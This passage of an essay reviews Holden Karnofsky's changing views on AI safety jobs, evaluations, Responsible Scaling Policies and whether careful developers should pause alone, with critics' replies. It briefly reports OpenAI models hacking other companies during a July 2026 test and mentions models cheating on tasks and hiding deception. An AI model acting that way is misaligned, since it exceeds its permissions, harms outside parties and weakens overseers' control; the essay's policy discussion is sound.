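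Cotra worried about the unilateralist's curse. When many well-meaning people could each start a risky project, it takes only one who overrates the benefits for it to go ahead. She therefore asked 47 relatively senior people, all with years of full-time work on AI risk, whether her plan would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else the money could buy. Thirty replied:

- 11 answered "positive".
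- 14 answered "lean positive".
- 4 answered "no idea".
- 1 answered "lean negative".
- Nobody answered "negative".

In November 2023 Cotra published the results and invited proposals. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been against the plan, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. How she chose the 47 is a bigger problem. She tried to cover every major school of thought, but she picked the names herself, and her husband, Christiano, was among those who answered. The survey wasn't anonymous, and she had a lot of influence over funding in the respondents' field. One critic said an independent party should have run it. The survey is good evidence that the plan had support beyond a single optimist, but weaker evidence that the plan was good.

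Some of the written answers are more informative than the totals. Habryka leaned positive if the money went to small experiments costing less than about $1 million. Spending $5 million to train a model on a wide range of game environments seemed bad to him, because that would improve agents instead of just measuring them. Measuring agents can be hard to separate from improving them, since researchers may have to build a good agent to find out what agents can do. Nate Soares had no idea whether the plan was good. He feared that tests would give people a false sense of security, and he thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do once a test found something dangerous.

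### From vigilance to 39 projects

By January 2024 Karnofsky had more specific jobs to recommend. *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* suggested the UK's AI Safety Institute, fellowships that lead into American policy work, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It also listed Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but only for alignment research and work on their policies for handling dangerous capabilities.

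Many of these jobs served one plan. Researchers would test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and developers would have to add safeguards if the tests found any. If nobody could make a system safe, regulators would stop its training or release. Much of the work could therefore slow AI development as well as speed it up. But Karnofsky chose the organizations largely because they had at least ten openings on a job board and could offer newcomers a smooth start, which is weak evidence of how much good each job does.

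His advice had become much simpler by the 80,000 Hours interview, which lists 39 projects he wanted to see. In 2023 he had warned that people couldn't just take instructions in most of the jobs on his list. In the interview he told listeners to find an organization they liked, get a manager and "do what they ask you to try doing." If several jobs seem about equally useful, he would choose by personal fit, because estimates of their impact are too noisy to help much. He would also lean a little towards non-profits, simply because companies have so many of the openings.

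Many of these projects give quick feedback. Researchers can see, for instance, whether a new training method makes a model cheat less on its tasks. But this feedback shows only that a technique works. Even when a technique works very well, as RLHF did, it is still hard to know whether it has made the world safer, so the earlier advice to stop and think about the big picture matters just as much for these jobs.

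The projects also differ in how much they could speed up AI. Stockpiling masks for a pandemic doesn't make AI more capable, but training AI to do alignment research might, because a system that is good at it will probably be good at other AI research too. Karnofsky wants developers to train AI for alignment research specifically, but it isn't clear how far they can separate that skill from skill at other AI research.

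If ten companies have similar AI models and only three protect theirs from theft, a thief can steal from the other seven, so one company's security work achieves little. Karnofsky has become more interested in stopping people, or AI systems themselves, from secretly tampering with a model. Three models that nobody has tampered with are valuable even if the other seven are compromised, so one person's work can help even if some companies don't take part.

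In the interview, Karnofsky also argues for working at a leading company such as Anthropic. He says its staff can develop cheap safety measures that other companies copy, compete with rivals to be more responsible, and tell the world how the most powerful models behave. But competitors will most readily copy safety measures that also improve their products, which are also the ones most likely to speed up AI. Karnofsky mentions that some people see RLHF's popularity as a sign that it was a commercial innovation all along, but he doesn't take a side.

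### Should worried staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gave nearly the opposite advice in October 2026 in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He says he played down the risks for years so that he could keep doing the work he loved. He thinks companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because they can conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also notes that each American company claims to be the only one that will use advanced AI morally. Each is making the Company X argument about itself, and Bengio rejects it because he thinks none of them is ready to build such AI safely.

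His call followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Coxon said that his colleagues had come to accept the race and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies may be heading for catastrophe.

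People who leave can also keep working on safety. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained his move to METR by arguing that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. An outside evaluator doesn't have to keep up with competitors and has less reason to play down bad results. Another option is LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. LawZero could also advance AI capabilities as a side effect, though, if companies adopt its methods to make their products more useful.

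Bengio accepts that there are good reasons to stay at an AI company, especially access to information and resources. Karnofsky expects that if everyone who shares his worries avoided AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off. Both men have a stake in where people work, since Karnofsky's family owns part of Anthropic and Bengio is recruiting for LawZero.

The right choice probably depends on the job. Bengio's case for leaving is strongest for people who make models more capable, although someone else will often take over their work, so one resignation may not slow development much. Karnofsky's case for staying is strongest for people who protect models from tampering or study unreleased ones for signs of deception, because outsiders rarely have the access to do that. The choice is harder for a safety researcher whose results mostly help the company release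 its next model. Their work may speed up the release, but without them the company may release the model with weaker safeguards.

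## Should careful AI developers hold back when others will not?

An AI company that stops training new models risks more than an employee who quits, because it may lose its place at the front of the field while its rivals carry on. Karnofsky now thinks a careful company generally shouldn't stop alone, although he still wishes the whole world would go more slowly. He held versions of both views in 2023.

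### Why later seemed better

In *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (February 2023), Karnofsky advised against flashy demos as part of a broader case for developing transformative AI later. He wanted more time for safety work to mature and, he hoped, for more people to understand the risks.

He considered three arguments on the other side:

- The balance of power between countries may get worse, so a delay could let the wrong government take the lead.
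- The later powerful AI arrives, the more computers there will be to run it. If developers built it tomorrow, they could run only so many copies. In 50 years they might run far more, and the world would change more abruptly.
- Speeding up may help a careful company win, which is the Company X argument again.

Karnofsky accepted that the third argument has some force, so he called the trade-offs difficult and his conclusion a best guess. His main reply was that transformative AI might be very close. He put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 10% or more, and much of the work that could make it safer had barely begun. This is a fairly good answer to the first argument, because the balance of power may not change much in a few years. It's a weaker answer to the second, because chips accumulate even during a short delay.

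In the same post he urged companies to work out in advance when they would stop training more powerful models. But he thought their commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future in enough detail.

### The pauses he wanted and feared

Karnofsky went further in *We're Not Ready*, published in October 2023. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would enforce a global pause on efforts to make AI generally more capable, including work on better algorithms and the production of chips for large training runs. Developers would resume only as far as they could with negligible risk of catastrophe, then stop again. He thought this could take decades.

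He hadn't believed this a few years earlier. He changed his mind because AI models had become good enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and because he couldn't rule out that slightly better ones would be dangerous.

But he worried that campaigning for a full pause might produce a partial one, and he gave two examples. In the first, Congress bans training runs larger than those behind the best existing models until scientists can put a convincing limit on the risk, and much of the public supports the ban. Karnofsky thought this would probably be good. In the second, which he thought would be bad, a president orders a pause that officials enforce patchily and the other party will probably cancel.

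The second pause could backfire because companies would keep buying chips and improving their algorithms while they waited. Once the order lapsed, they could put all of these to use at once, and AI might advance much faster than if nobody had paused. People might also decide that the campaigners had raised a false alarm. And if the rules relied on companies' honesty, the most worried developers would obey them and fall behind the least worried.

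The first pause has some of the same weaknesses, since it doesn't restrict chips or algorithms and Karnofsky would accept weak enforcement at the start. He preferred it because it would show other countries that the US took the danger seriously, and he hoped stronger rules would follow. He had little confidence in either judgement.

He also feared that some countries would pause while others did not. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. Chinese companies learn from American models and may steal American algorithms, so a slowdown in the US would slow China as well.

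One reader of *We're Not Ready* thought Karnofsky was underrating the public. Surveys suggested that a strictly enforced global pause would get quite a lot of support, and the reader thought moral disapproval could shut down much of the industry even without new laws. Another reader doubted that support would survive a ban on better chips, which would hurt companies like Nvidia and destroy many jobs. More recent polls show that Americans want stricter rules even if the US loses some of its lead over China, but they don't show how many jobs people would give up. Karnofsky thought at least someone should campaign for a pause, partly to find out how far the public would go.

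### Why Anthropic dropped its implied promise

Karnofsky backed Responsible Scaling Policies as a compromise, because people who disagreed about the danger might still agree that a company should stop if its safeguards fell behind its models. Many people understood Anthropic's policy as a promise to stop even if no one else did.

Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that implied promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires the company to publish risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

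Karnofsky explained that the next set of safeguards would have required protecting models from thieves backed by governments. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of needing these safeguards within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have them ready without stopping development, potentially for years. Staff knew that the company would suffer badly if they judged a model too dangerous. Karnofsky doesn't think they judged unreasonably, but he felt pressure to conclude that models were safe.

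In response to some people's hope that a pause would at least alert the world, Karnofsky points to a "grey zone" in which a developer cannot show that a risk is low but also cannot convince others that it is high. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against people using its models to make weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

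A company that stops at the start of the grey zone has little evidence to justify its decision. Karnofsky thinks most people would see it as crying wolf, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff. He also thinks a company has more influence when proposing a general slowdown if it is in the lead.

One critic replied that if nobody can measure the risk, companies should be more careful, and that Anthropic had instead removed its red lines. Karnofsky answered that stricter commitments aren't always safer and that the new policy puts Anthropic in a better position to reduce risk worldwide. The critic's point is strong for the industry as a whole, where Karnofsky would largely agree, but weaker for a single company, because most of the danger remains if only that company stops.

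Karnofsky thinks it could be right in future for one developer to stop alone, for instance to warn people when there is persuasive evidence and politicians are ready to listen. He has a private document about when that might be, but doesn't trust himself to turn it into a firm rule. Until he publishes the document, outsiders can't tell whether those conditions have been met.

### Do the other companies want to slow down?

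People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer everyone to slow down but races because it would lose out by slowing down alone. If that is right, an agreement to slow down would help them all, as long as each could check that the others were keeping to it.

Karnofsky rejects the description of this situation as a failure to cooperate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that too many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks or don't care about them, and would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down. He compared the situation to fighting off tigers in the wilderness.

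Karnofsky's case against stopping alone doesn't depend on whether other developers secretly want to slow down, because a company that slows alone loses out even in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone would be better off slowing together. But what the others want does affect whether a careful company should expect anyone to follow its example. He said he would have "egg on my face" if everyone secretly wanted to slow down, and that it would greatly surprise him if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or AI developers in China.

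Some AI developers have since said publicly that the industry may need to slow down. After OpenAI's models hacked other companies during a test in July 2026, Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training and that the industry might have to pace its progress, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Meta's chief scientist, had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. When Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI all agreed publicly (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026), but Nvidia's chief executive did not.

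Agreeing in public is easy, and some of these people may have changed their minds only after the hack, so Karnofsky could have been right when he spoke. He had also written that the situation might change. But the race now looks more like a coordination problem than he suggested, and the hack did more than months of careful testing to move people through the grey zone.

That makes a limited pause more attractive. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that one leading company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody follows. The company would lose some ground, but much less than if it had promised to stop for good. Karnofsky's objection about rivals' fundraising and recruitment still applies, but it is weaker if those rivals have just said they want to slow down too.

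### Has Karnofsky changed his mind?

| Question | Karnofsky in 2023 | Karnofsky in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would the world be better off going more slowly? | Yes | Yes |
| Should a careful company bind itself to stop alone? | Generally not | No |
| Was 2023 a good time for a global pause? | Yes, if everyone agreed | A later pause would have been better |
| Will governments enforce a slowdown? | Perhaps, as more people agree on the risks | He saw little political will |
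| How should a company choose its safety goals? | Work out what would make the risk low | Choose goals that are ambitious but achievable |

Karnofsky didn't reverse his position on whether a company should stop alone. He had favoured non-binding commitments from the start, and METR's first description of these policies, which he helped develop, let a company continue in some cases if its rivals posed an unacceptable risk. He did lower his expectations of governments, and he says he had hoped for better.

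Karnofsky has changed his mind more clearly about the pause he wanted in 2023. At the time, he thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models. In a 2026 reply to Oliver Habryka, he said that a global pause then would have given up many opportunities for alignment research while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe. That judgment relies partly on hindsight, because nobody knew in 2023 that the next few models would be safe enough. But his change of mind shows how hard it is to choose when to pause, and pausing too late could be far worse than pausing too early.

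His original warning also applies to Anthropic. Its chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a leading company can get others to adopt better safety practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Karnofsky accepts that AI would advance somewhat more slowly without Anthropic, but still thinks the world is better off with it. That conclusion depends on how much safer Anthropic makes the rest of the industry, so new facts about governments and rivals don't establish it.

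### Broken promises and money

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that breaking assurances about the policy damages trust and makes future agreements between companies and governments harder (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that people chose jobs and supported Anthropic partly because of such assurances. He quotes Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. In 2023 one employee, Evan Hubinger, scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear.

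He also points to a change in Anthropic's policy. Under the previous policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. Under the new one, Anthropic is willing to reach that level before its rivals do.

Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thinks that Anthropic should have stopped just to keep its word. Both would rather it openly admit that it won't keep its promises than quietly break them later, but they want it to face consequences for making promises it couldn't keep. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that its commitment was firm, although the policy always allowed revisions. He says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. Habryka doesn't accuse Karnofsky himself, and says that his statements were consistent.

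This is the most damaging criticism of version 3, because Karnofsky wants governments to eventually make everyone slow down, and companies will accept that more readily if they can believe what their rivals say.

Other readers raised Karnofsky's financial interest. One was astonished that people had written so much about the new policy without mentioning that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his wife, would become billionaires when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Karnofsky's family already had this stake when he wrote that he would pause AI everywhere, so the stake doesn't simply dictate his views. But self-interest can easily influence his view of whether the public would ignore a pause, because that is largely guesswork.

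Critics also say Anthropic treats political will as something it can't affect. One reader, I.M.J. McInnis, wanted Amodei to tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Karnofsky says he constantly tells people how frightening the situation is, without much effect. But he doesn't run a leading AI company, and Amodei, who does, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Since Karnofsky wrote his defence, members of Congress have proposed letting the government block dangerous models, so political will may have been easier to build than he thought.

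### What waiting costs

Amodei objects to a pause partly because of what AI could do for medicine, science and poor people. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, a researcher known as davidad goes further and argues that racing is now the best way to make things go well for most people alive today. If they are right, even Karnofsky's caution in 2023 may have been excessive. His list of arguments against delay didn't include the people who would die waiting for treatments that AI might have found.

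By a rough calculation, delaying powerful AI by a year would save lives on average if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, and the calculation assumes, very generously, that powerful AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived. A cut of 0.75 points is a small part of the risk if the risk is 10% or higher, as Karnofsky believed, but most of it if the risk is 1%.

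The delay also has to make AI safer, and it won't if researchers learn little in the meantime. This argument counts mostly against a global pause. If only one company stops, its rivals will produce most of the same benefits and risks almost as soon.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Nine months after dropping its implied promise, Anthropic did slow down by itself. Amodei announced in November 2026 that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage in which he said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

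Anthropic's delay of a training run will probably make little difference to when the world gets dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's forecasting model gives a median effect of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. That is about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. Anthropic didn't stop its research, so it can keep making progress during the delay.

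What a company holds back can matter more than how long it waits. Anthropic is trying out a rule against using a new leading model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day and 14-day estimates both depend on the same model of how AI speeds up its own development, so their agreement that the delays are short isn't independent evidence.

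In February, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any leading company would slow down by a significant amount because of a policy like the RSP. Anthropic has now shown that a leading company can choose to delay a major training run on its own, without being forced to by an incident or a binding promise. Its six-week delay is significant compared with a typical lead over American rivals, but tiny compared with the years that Lifland thinks the world needs.

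We can't tell from the delay whether a longer pause that also stopped research would achieve as little. The delay also doesn't test Karnofsky's fear of crying wolf, because Anthropic presented it as a precaution, not an alarm. It's too early to know whether rivals will follow Anthropic or use the time to catch up. The forecast covers only when dangerous AI arrives, so it leaves out any benefit from making Anthropic's next model harder to steal or better aligned.

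Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted companies to agree on a predictable pace that outsiders could verify, and to use the extra time for serious safety controls, which still seemed to be missing.
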